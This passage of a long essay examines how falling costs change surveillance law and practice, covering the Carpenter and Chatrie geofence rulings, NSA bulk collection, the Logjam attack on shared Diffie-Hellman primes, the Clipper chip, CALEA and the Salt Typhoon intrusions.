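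"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" concedes that the figure of ten is "somewhat arbitrary". This makes no difference for a month of tracking, because GPS would have to cost 29 times the paper's estimate before the ratio fell below ten. It matters a great deal for a single day, when GPS tracking costs $240 and a beeper $2,720, a ratio of 11.3. If fitting and removing either device took five agent-hours instead of four, the ratio would drop to 9.6 and the police would need no warrant under the rule. The rule also compares each technology only with the one before it, so three successive inventions that each made tracking five times cheaper would cut its cost 125-fold without any of them reaching the threshold.

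Kerr, whose theory the tenfold rule borrows, criticized the Jones concurrences, complaining that nobody had given a coherent account of how to apply their logic to other techniques. The rule is an attempt to supply one. He also objected to resting the law on what people expect. Hardly anyone knows how often the police track suspects, so people's guesses differ and are a poor foundation for a constitutional right. Bankston and Soltani answer that their test ignores beliefs and relies on costs that anybody can check.

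This is a fair reply for agents' wages but a weaker one for phone companies' charges. Those charges are also facts, but a person's constitutional rights should not depend on a company's prices.

An older objection comes from *Knotts*, in which the Court refused to equate police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Bankston and Soltani say they welcome more efficient police work but are concerned about radical increases in police power that come without any new legal limit. This would also answer Scalia, if one accepts that the Fourth Amendment protects a balance of power between the police and the public. Someone who reads the amendment as a list of things the police may not do will find the cost of doing them irrelevant.

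### From four weeks to two hours

The Supreme Court never adopted a numerical threshold, but it took up Alito's reasoning about cost in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The case concerned the time-stamped records that a phone company keeps each time a phone connects to one of its antennas. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained Timothy Carpenter's records without a warrant. The records showed his location an average of 101 times a day, to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the police carry out a search when they obtain seven days of such records. It quoted Alito's remark that long pursuits used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken".

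The majority added that phone records exist for everyone and reach back in time. This makes the fall in cost larger than Bankston and Soltani's table suggests. Agents cannot follow someone in the past, so to learn Carpenter's earlier movements by tailing him, the police would have had to start before they suspected him. Since they could not have known whom they would later suspect, they would have had to follow everyone.

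*Carpenter* also limited the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information that they hand to a business. The Court had developed the doctrine in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers. It declined to extend the doctrine to phone location records, because they reveal so much and because people need a phone to take part in modern life. The Court did not decide whether the police could obtain less than a week of these records without a warrant.

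The next case concerned two hours of them. On 20 May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had apparently been using a phone, but the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose the phones that were in a particular area at a particular time. The area was a circle of 150 metres around the credit union, and the company was Google, whose optional Location History service recorded a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. As the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes it, the search had three steps:

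1. Google supplied anonymous location data for the 19 users inside the circle during the hour around the robbery.
2. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of each one's movements, both inside and outside the circle.
3. The officers chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and left straight after it.

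On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search. Writing for the majority, Elena Kagan rejected the government's proposal to exempt a few hours of location data. She wrote that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that officers who can pick any two hours from a complete record have the whole record at their disposal. It also did not matter that Chatrie had switched the service on himself, because people do not give up their rights by using a phone in the ordinary way. Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on, sometimes warning that a device would not "work correctly" otherwise.

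Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the records were Chatrie's own property, a kind of electronic diary, so the Fourth Amendment protected them as it would a paper diary. He also asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer may follow the same person for the same time without a warrant.

Alito dissented, as he had in *Carpenter*, although both majorities used his argument about cost. In his view the argument applied only to long surveillance, and two hours was far too short. He added that the circle surrounded a public place, that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google, and that most of Google's users managed without the service. He warned that the Court had left no principled line between phone locations, which now need a warrant, and bank records, which don't, even though they reveal almost as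 much. Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett also dissented and each joined parts of his opinion.

Alito and Gorsuch have a point if cost is the only consideration. By Bankston and Soltani's figures, following a car covertly for two hours costs $550, which any police force can afford. But the police in Midlothian did not know whom to follow until at least three weeks after the robbery, when it was too late for any number of agents to follow the suspect during those two hours.

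The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid and sent that question back to the lower court. To be valid under the Fourth Amendment, a warrant must rest on probable cause and describe what the police may search. Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. They had asked for further data on all 19 people and shortened the list only because Google insisted. The Court also did not address the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers obtained under a warrant they reasonably believed to be valid. Alito thought the exception would almost certainly keep Chatrie in prison, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

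### How Google closed its own database

A warrant requirement restrains geofence searches less than one might expect, because the police were already getting warrants for them. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Applying for a warrant takes an officer some time, but that time doesn't grow with the number of people the warrant covers.

Some geofence warrants covered thousands of people. Google (2026), in a brief to the Court in Chatrie's case, described a warrant for seven areas of Albuquerque that would have exposed more than 3,000 users, over a thousand of them at funeral services at an Islamic centre. The main suspect was not among them, because he had never switched Location History on. Another warrant covered 2.5 square miles of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. Google has objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants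 since 2022, and in over 2,500 cases the police never replied, which suggests that they had asked mainly because asking took little effort. However, Google chose these examples to support its case, from warrants that it had fought.

The practice ended, at least for Google's records, because the company changed where it kept them. More than 500 million users had enabled Location History, which stored their movements in one central repository on Google's servers, so a single query could find every phone near a crime. In December 2023, Google's *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* announced that each phone would gradually come to hold its own record and, by default, delete it after three months instead of 18. Users could still keep a backup on Google's servers, but Google would encrypt it so that even its own staff could not read it. Without encryption, the backups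 would have amounted to a new central database.

By July 2025 Google had moved or deleted all the old records, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History. Almost a year later the justices ruled that such a request was a search, but they have not decided whether a warrant for one can be valid. The December 2023 post presented the change as a way to give users more control and did not mention the police. Google may also have been glad to stop arguing over thousands of warrants.

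The redesign changed the cost of searching location records in the same way that end-to-end encryption changes the cost of reading messages. The police can still try to get into the phone of somebody they already suspect, but they can no longer search everybody's records at once to find a suspect, which was the purpose of a geofence. The redesign therefore hinders mass searches far more than targeted ones, as we would expect from the argument for strong cryptography, although this is mainly because the data was moved, with encryption protecting the copies.

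The change is also narrow, because phone companies still hold records of the antennas that phones connect to, and no redesign of an app can remove those. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although Google is the only company known to have complied with one. Many other apps collect locations. The UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. American agencies have also bought location data from brokers. The Record pointed out in March 2026 that the Court's decision could still matter for companies that had not changed their practices, whereas Alito took the redesign as a reason not to hear the case.

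Google made this choice itself, and nothing in the ruling would stop it from moving the records back. The change benefits everyone at the funerals in Albuquerque as well as future robbers who carry phones, because a warrant like the one that led the police to Chatrie would now return no Location History.

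## NSA bulk collection and the encryption of the web

The detectives in Midlothian needed a warrant before Google would search its records for them, but American intelligence agencies collected telegrams without a judge's approval. From August 1945 to May 1975, in an operation called SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its Army predecessors copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. The Church Committee (1975), a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, made the operation public over the objections of several of its own members.

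### From paper tape to watch lists

Military censors had screened international telegrams during the Second World War, and the Army wanted to keep seeing some of them in peacetime. It sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies. An official at ITT refused outright. Western Union agreed, so the men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT and RCA then agreed, on condition that the Attorney General approved, although the companies' lawyers had advised against taking part. According to the Church Committee's later report, nobody at the companies could recall ever asking what the NSA did with the telegrams, and both sides denied that the companies got anything in return.

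Collection was cheap because so much of the traffic passed through three firms. At RCA's New York office, Army staff sorted punched paper tapes by hand. At Western Union, employees ran messages through a microfilm machine, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. The sorters identified foreign targets' telegrams by special codes in the headings. They could not select by content because there were too many telegrams to read.

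RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and by the next year the NSA could sort them by computer and pick out telegrams for analysts because they mentioned a particular name. In 1967 the Army asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on peace and Black power activists, and other agencies sent in names for "watch lists". By September 1973 the FBI alone had more than 600 people and organisations on them. The companies had agreed to an operation against foreign targets, and nobody told them it had changed.

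NSA analysts still read telegrams themselves, reviewing about 150,000 a month in the last two or three years of SHAMROCK. That is full-time work for 15 people at one minute per telegram, or for 75 at five minutes. Telephone calls took more labour. Staff at one station listened to calls between the United States and South America for evidence of drug trafficking. They sent fewer than 10 percent of the calls to headquarters, which passed on fewer than 10 percent of those.

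Storage also cost money. The NSA kept files on about 75,000 American citizens until 1974, when officials decided that the files were not worth the time, money and space. Disks have since become cheap, which removes most of that reason to discard files.

### Cables, companies and phone records

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 partly because of SHAMROCK. The act generally requires the government to get a secret court's approval for each target of electronic surveillance inside the United States. The documents Snowden gave journalists in 2013 described collection on a much larger scale. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, obtained data in three main ways.

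A tap on a fibre-optic cable copies the light passing through it, and computers search the copied data. The Guardian reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables by 2012, keeping content for three days and metadata for 30, and that 550 British and American analysts worked on the results. GCHQ and the NSA also tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, which the companies had not yet encrypted.

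Under Section 702 of FISA, the government could compel American providers to help it watch foreigners abroad. In the PRISM programme, it gave a company an email address or other identifier and received that account's messages. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from the American privacy group EPIC, points out that this also captures Americans' messages "incidentally" when they write to a target.

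**Phone records.** Under a different law, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the court ordered phone companies to hand over records of their customers' calls every day. The records included the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not the conversations. An analyst could start with a suspicious number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, calculated in 2014 that if each number had 75 contacts, one query would reach more than 420,000 numbers. The NSA queried about 300 starting numbers in 2012, which could expose over 120 million numbers if their contacts didn't overlap.

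Leaked slides and official reports give costs for only a few of these programmes. The second row of the table covers a narrower phone-records programme that replaced the original in 2015. In the newer programme, the phone companies kept the records and answered queries.

| Programme | Cost per year | People covered | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 2013 | about $20 million | 89,138 targets | $224 |
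| Phone records, 2018 | about $25 million | 19.4 million phone numbers and similar identifiers | $1.30 |

These figures leave out most of the cost of analysts' time, and the count of targets covers all of Section 702, including some cable taps. The PRISM figure may also be too high as a cost per person. In a large set of intercepted conversations that the Washington Post examined in 2014, nine of ten account holders were not targets. If that was typical, PRISM cost about $22 for each person whose messages it collected.

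The 2018 phone records came from only 11 targets, at about $2.3 million each. Collecting the records of everyone connected to those targets added very little to the cost. Danezis and Wittneben found a similar pattern in the activist network they studied.

In 2013 the NSA budgeted $278 million to pay telecommunications companies for access to their networks, the largest known payment of this kind. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many people's traffic this covered, so the figure can't be used to reliably calculate a cost per person.

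### One prime number, millions of connections

Encryption could have made the copied traffic unreadable, but much of the encryption in use was weak in a way that suited bulk collection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, demonstrated this weakness. People usually call it the Logjam paper, after an attack it describes.

The paper concerns the method Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976 for two computers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Both use the same large prime number *p* and a starting number *g*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*. The other chooses *b* and sends the remainder of *gᵇ*. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder again. Both get the remainder of *gᵃᵇ*, which becomes the key. The eavesdropper has seen *p*, *g*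 and the two remainders that were sent, and has to work out *a* or *b* from them, which is called the discrete logarithm problem.

The best known attack has two stages. The first takes nearly all the computing time and depends only on the prime. The second uses the stored results to find the secret in one connection. Engineers had built the same few primes into millions of machines, so an attacker could complete the first stage once for each prime and reuse the results against every machine that used it.

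Adrian and colleagues carried out the attack on 512-bit primes, a size left over from old American export rules. The first stage took about a week for each prime. After that, they could break a connection in 70 seconds on average.

"Imperfect Forward Secrecy" gives only estimates for the more common 1,024-bit primes. The first stage would take 45 million core-years (a year's work for 45 million processor cores), and the second would take 30 days on one core. Ordinary supercomputers capable of finishing the hardest part of the first stage in a year would cost about $11 billion. Purpose-built chips might reduce this to hundreds of millions of dollars, but that assumes an 80-fold saving that other researchers had estimated for a related problem, and the paper calls the assumption optimistic.

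Adrian and colleagues probably overestimated the computing work. They expected the computation for a 768-bit prime to take 36,500 core-years, but *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (Thomé, 2017) reports that another team did it in 2016 with about 5,000. That result lowers the estimate for a 1,024-bit prime to about 10 million core-years.

The team scanned the internet to see how many servers' traffic an eavesdropper could read after completing the first stage for one prime. The first three rows below are for the same prime, and the figure for websites is for a different one. A VPN carries an organisation's traffic through an encrypted tunnel, and administrators use SSH to control computers remotely.

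| Type of server | Servers exposed | Share of those measured |
|---|---|---|
| VPN, older protocol | 1.69 million | 66% |
| VPN, newer protocol | 726,000 | 64% |
| SSH | 3.6 million | 26% |
| Popular websites using encryption | 98,500 | 18% |

To get a cost per connection, suppose the first stage costs $300 million. The Titan supercomputer cost $94 million and had 300,000 cores. If a core lasts five years, 30 days of one core's time costs about $5, excluding electricity and staff.

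| Connections broken | Share of the first stage | Second stage | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $5 | $300 million |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $5 | about $30,000 |
| 1 million | $300 | $5 | $305 |
| 100 million | $3 | $5 | $8 |

This makes sense only for an agency that wants to read a great many connections. A detective interested in one suspect would never pay for it, and a small country could not afford it. Encryption of this kind therefore stops nearly everybody except the largest mass collector, which contradicts the premise that encryption hinders mass surveillance more than targeted surveillance. Bernstein (2015) argues more generally, in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, that attacking many keys together is often much more cost-effective than attacking one.

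The NSA could have afforded a discrete logarithm attack, since American signals intelligence had a budget of $10.5 billion in 2012, about $1.50 for every person in the world. Leaked documents describe a system that collected both sides of a VPN's key exchange and sent them to powerful computers, with the goal of recovering 100,000 keys an hour. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* argues that this design fits such an attack better than the alternatives, but concedes that the NSA may have had another method.

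Reaching the target of 100,000 keys an hour, at 30 core-days a key, would take 72 million ordinary processor cores running constantly, or 240 Titans. The paper describes special chips that cost $2 each to make and do the work of about three cores. If these chips could do the whole second stage, some 22 million of them would be enough, at an affordable cost of roughly $43 million. The hypothesis is therefore plausible only for an agency that had built its own hardware.

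The weakness was much easier to fix than to exploit. Doubling the prime's length to 2,048 bits makes the first stage about a billion times harder, and newer methods based on elliptic curves avoid the problem altogether. However, security experts had responded to the Snowden disclosures by promoting Diffie-Hellman for its forward secrecy. On many servers this may have reduced security, because the method it replaced used keys that an attacker had to break one server at a time.

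### Free certificates

Most web pages in 2013 were sent unencrypted, so anyone who intercepted them could read them. A browser opens an encrypted connection only if the site has a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to that site. Certificates usually cost money, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand. The expense and work were trivial for a bank but enough to put off the owner of a small site.

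Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates that software can install and renew. Its founders came from Mozilla, EFF and the University of Michigan, and included J. Alex Halderman, who co-wrote the Logjam paper. According to Mozilla, its Firefox browser loaded under 30 percent of pages over an encrypted connection around the end of 2013. By 2025 the share was about 80 percent worldwide and about 95 percent in the United States.

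The IETF's 2014 resolution to make mass monitoring more expensive also affected the web's encryption protocol. The version the IETF published in 2018 dropped the older, weaker methods of agreeing on a key, including those that used the small primes.

Snowden's disclosures were only one reason encryption spread across the web. Companies also wanted to protect passwords on public wireless networks and stop internet providers from inserting advertisements, and Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014. But the disclosures made the large firms move faster. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centres within months of learning about the taps.

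One of the NSA slides that Snowden leaked displayed Wikipedia's logo among examples of why unencrypted web traffic was worth collecting. At the time, anyone tapping a cable could see which article a person was reading. In June 2015 Wikipedia began to encrypt every connection. An eavesdropper on the cable can now normally see that somebody is connected to Wikipedia, for how long and how much data passes, but not which article they are reading. To find that out, an agency has to get into the reader's device, obtain the information from Wikipedia, or store the encrypted traffic and hope to break it later.

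Web encryption leaves some metadata exposed, and that metadata is valuable, which was the premise of the phone-records programme. It also protects data only in transit, so it did not stop orders under Section 702. The number of Section 702 targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. Some of that growth may reflect the loss of readable traffic on cables, but the number of people using American services also grew, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed.

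### Reading less about terrorism

The NSA was collecting the same data in May 2013 as in June, but in June the public knew about it. This gave researchers an unusual chance to test whether people behave differently when they think somebody is watching.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the disclosures. They had asked people to rate how sensitive each term was. Searches for terms that the raters thought might get them into trouble with the American government fell by about 5 percent.

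In *Chilling Effects*, Penney listed several weaknesses in that study. It covered too short a period to show whether the change lasted. Google supplied scaled figures instead of raw counts. The study had no true control group, and people might have made the same searches on another search engine. Penney instead used raw counts of visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles matching terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, then estimated whether the level and trend of visits changed abruptly in June 2013.

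Visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after the Snowden revelations. *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by Citizen Lab, where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall at nearly 30 percent, while The Intercept (2016) reported 20 percent. The larger figure is probably the sudden drop that the statistical model estimated, and the smaller one is probably a comparison of averages. Two further results make fear of surveillance a more convincing explanation. Visits fell most for the topics that people rated as most sensitive, and The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that visits to articles about American security forces fell much less.

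The main doubt is whether the decline had another cause. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, so some decline by the summer was likely anyway. The counts also don't show where readers were, although Americans made up about 43 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, and found that people changed their behaviour only briefly.

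Together, the studies are decent evidence that publicity about surveillance put some people off reading about lawful subjects, though how many people and for how long is uncertain. They are weaker evidence that the NSA gained power this way, because it had tried hard to keep the programmes secret, and they could not frighten people until somebody revealed them.

### Was the haystack worth having?

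The agencies argued that they needed bulk collection because, as with the location records in *Carpenter*, nobody knows in advance whose past records will matter. Their favourite example was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who had called a known al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. They said the phone-records programme would have revealed that he was in the United States. In the summer of 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, also said the agency's surveillance programmes had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar activities.

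The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the Board thought the FBI might well have found him without it. In al-Mihdhar's case, the agencies already knew about both him and the safe house but had failed to share what they knew. They could have obtained the records of his calls without collecting everybody's.

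Two of the Board's five members dissented in part. They compared the programme to insurance, which can be worth buying even if the holder has never made a claim. The argument has some force when a programme has run for only a few years, but this one had run under court orders since 2006, and its successor did little better. The successor, which the NSA shut down, cost about $100 million between 2015 and 2019 and led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have.

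An agency held records on millions of people and identified almost nobody it would otherwise have missed, which comes close to one of the results that would cast doubt on the link between surveillance and power. But the Board was judging the records as a tool against terrorism. An agency that wanted to map a protest movement, as the Army did in 1967, would start with names it already had and could use the same records to find everybody those people called.

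The Board took a much better view of Section 702, which it judged valuable in 2014 and again in 2023. The government chose its targets under that law, though it chose a great many, so the evidence of usefulness favours targeted surveillance over bulk collection.

### Section 702 after June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but collection has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and that companies must still obey them. The FISA court reportedly approved the latest orders in March 2026. According to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), they run until 17 March 2027.

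In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pressing for renewal before the new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want major reforms first, above all a warrant requirement for searching the collected messages for Americans' communications. In December 2024 a federal judge in New York accepted the argument that the Constitution already requires such a warrant, but the surveillance court has rejected it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

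If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants from an American company, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It used such orders against only about 400 targets in 2022, compared with some 246,000 under Section 702. Many of those 246,000 would not qualify, and because each of the rest would require paperwork, the cost of surveillance would again rise with the number of people watched. The NSA could still tap cables abroad, which Section 702 doesn't govern, but most of the web traffic on them is now encrypted.

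## Wiretap access built into networks: the Clipper chip, CALEA and Salt Typhoon

As far as anyone has shown, the shared primes that exposed so many servers were an accident. But in the 1990s the American government pressed companies to weaken the security of communications on purpose, in ways it expected only its own investigators to exploit. This effort failed with encrypted telephones but succeeded with the telephone network.

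### A chip with a spare key

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls well enough to defeat any eavesdropper of the time, including the police. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a large number of the devices. AT&T recalled the original model, and the White House announced Clipper in April 1993. Other manufacturers also had a reason to use Clipper, because they could freely export products containing it. American law treated encryption as a munition, and the government refused export licences for products it could not break.

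The chip's cipher was strong. The deliberate weakness was a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which each chip sent at the start of a call. It held the chip's serial number, a locked copy of the key for that call, and a checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was valid. A "family key" common to all Clipper devices encrypted the whole field. To listen to a call, investigators had to take four steps:

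1. They recorded the call and opened its access field with the family key, which revealed the serial number.
2. They sent the serial number to two escrow agencies, the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each agency held one share of the chip's own key, and one share was useless without the other.
3. They combined the two shares to get the chip's key.
4. They used it to unlock the key for that call, and so the call itself.

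Splitting the key meant that a corrupt official at one agency could not decrypt anything alone. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, and the split protected only the first request for a chip's key. Once investigators had that key, they could decrypt every call made with the chip, including calls from before the warrant. Anyone with the family key could also see, without asking either agency, which chips were in use.

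Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a different problem in 1994. The receiving chip did not have the sender's key, so it could not check that the access field held anything useful to the police. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random fields until the chip accepted one, and then use strong encryption without giving the government the access it had reserved for itself. The flaw did not let outsiders listen to anybody. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary.

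Buyers already had reasons to avoid Clipper. The phones cost more than $1,000 each, while ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt calls. The NSA kept the cipher secret, so outside experts could not examine it. Criminals had no reason to choose a phone that the police had announced they could tap. Only AT&T ever made a full product with the chip, and by 1996 the government had given up on Clipper. Since hardly anyone used it, Clipper is poor evidence about whether outsiders would eventually have stolen the keys.

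In *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether cheap wiretaps were worth preserving. A Clipper chip cost about $3 more than an equivalent chip without the access field. Hanson calculated that adding a Clipper chip to every American phone line would cost $424 million, while the police had spent $51.7 million on 904 wiretaps in 1993. He suggested letting phone companies charge the police what each wiretap cost them, so that the police would buy only the ones they thought were worth the price.

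### CALEA and the price of a tap

Unlike the Clipper chip, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994, is mandatory. It requires phone companies to build networks that can pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to the police as they happen. It does not restrict encryption, and a company need not decrypt calls if it doesn't hold the key.

Congress set aside $500 million for equipment that companies had installed by the start of 1995, and they generally had to pay for anything newer. *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had spent about $450 million, mostly on software licences. By the FBI's estimate, the software was running on only 10 to 20 percent of landline switches, the machines that route calls.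 One mobile phone company said it had spent about $40 million of its own money.

American courts authorised about 12,800 wiretaps between 1997 and 2005, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The FBI's spending comes to roughly $35,000 per wiretap. That figure overstates the cost per use, because phone companies also use the equipment for national-security taps and for recording the numbers a suspect calls.

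The audit also compared wiretaps with and without the new features.

| | Traditional wiretap | Wiretap with CALEA features |
|---|---|---|
| How the company sets it up | At the switch, with police present | Remotely, from one central location |
| Wait before police receive data | Up to several weeks | Often less than a day |
| Typical fee to the police | $250 | $2,200 |

Each tap took less work, but the police paid nearly nine times as much for it. One company told the auditors that its bills mostly covered overtime and recouped what it had spent on hardware and software. Because the fee passed on a fixed cost in instalments, it is a bad guide to the marginal cost, as are the prices that phone companies charged for location data. The fees did restrain the police, much as Hanson had proposed. Of the 82 surveyed agencies that conducted electronic surveillance, 31 told the DOJ Office of the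 Inspector General that the charges limited how many intercepts they made.

Even $2,200 is a small part of what a wiretap costs. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives an average of $92,963 for installing and monitoring a tap, based on the 804 wiretaps for which prosecutors reported costs. The table shows earlier averages. The 1993 figure is from Hanson, and the 2019 and 2020 figures are from a summary by the Defender Services Office (2021), which supports federal public defenders.

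| Year | Average cost of a wiretap |
|---|---|
| 1993 | $57,256 |
| 2007 | $48,477 |
| 2019 | $75,160 |
| 2020 | $119,418 |
| 2024 | $80,730 |
| 2025 | $92,963 |

The table omits 2023, when the official average was about $1.7 million. U.S. Courts traced that figure to one investigation in Suffolk, New York, with a reported cost of $4.5 billion, which is too large to be credible.

The 1993 figure is about $128,000 in 2025 prices, so three decades of automation have cut the cost of a wiretap by little more than a quarter. GPS cut the cost of following a car for a month by a factor of several hundred. The saving is smaller for wiretaps because somebody still has to listen. Hanson reported that most of the money in 1993 paid for the time police officers spent listening to 1.7 million conversations. American law also requires officers to avoid recording conversations unrelated to the case, which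 usually means listening live.

The 2025 report gives no separate total for wages, but they are probably still most of the cost. The average tap ran for 47 days and cost nearly $2,000 a day. That would pay for about 40 hours of work a day at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent. Two monthly fees of $2,200 each would account for less than 5 percent of the tap's cost.

CALEA therefore made collection quicker without making wiretapping cheap, and American police did not use it for mass surveillance. Courts authorised 4,148 wiretaps in 2015 and 1,735 in 2025, the latter about one for every 200,000 people. It is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the cost of listening and how much from having to convince a judge. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into the same equipment doesn't need a judge's approval, and may want only a few dozen people's calls.

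### Strangers on the line

From the summer of 2004 until March 2005, intruders used built-in wiretap functions to listen to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the operation. Vodafone's Ericsson switches came with the wiretap functions, but Vodafone had not bought the system for managing them. The intruders installed software that turned the functions on, hid the evidence and sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid phones. Ericsson discovered the software only after some customers' text messages failed to arrive. Greek investigators came to suspect American intelligence, but no court has established who was responsible.

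The Athens intruders secretly copied calls using software the manufacturer had already written for the police. They went undetected for months, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such intrusions are rare.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into far more companies. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the group might have compromised the companies' wiretap systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Salt Typhoon Hacked AT&T, Verizon*. The following month, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The hackers had also stolen many customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a smaller number of people, mostly in government or politics. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's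 *PRC cyber-espionage campaign penetrates US telecom infrastructure* adds that they reached phone lines used by Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance.

AT&T told Fortune (2024) that the hackers had targeted only a few people of interest to foreign intelligence and that it no longer detected them in its network. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the number of affected companies has since grown to hundreds. T-Mobile mostly escaped because its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised machine in a data centre near Seattle and cut its cable.

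The wiretap information was valuable in itself, because a list of the phones that American investigators are tapping can show a foreign government which of its agents they have found. But CALEA probably did not cause the break-in. The hackers are thought to have entered through flaws in ordinary Cisco routers. Even without CALEA, phone companies would have kept call records for billing, and calls mostly cross their networks in a form the companies can read. Salt Typhoon is good evidence that companies cannot reliably keep a capable state out of their wiretap systems, but the Athens case is better evidence that a wiretap system can make an intruder's work easier.

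The official advice that followed was awkward for supporters of exceptional access. In December 2024 CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, such as Signal. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the Bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it to.

A federal cybersecurity agency warned in a 2022 report that weaknesses in the phone networks were "perilous" (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*), but the government withheld the report (iTnews, *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*). A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment or network connections in the United States (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their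 networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, which suggests but doesn't prove that the company helped.

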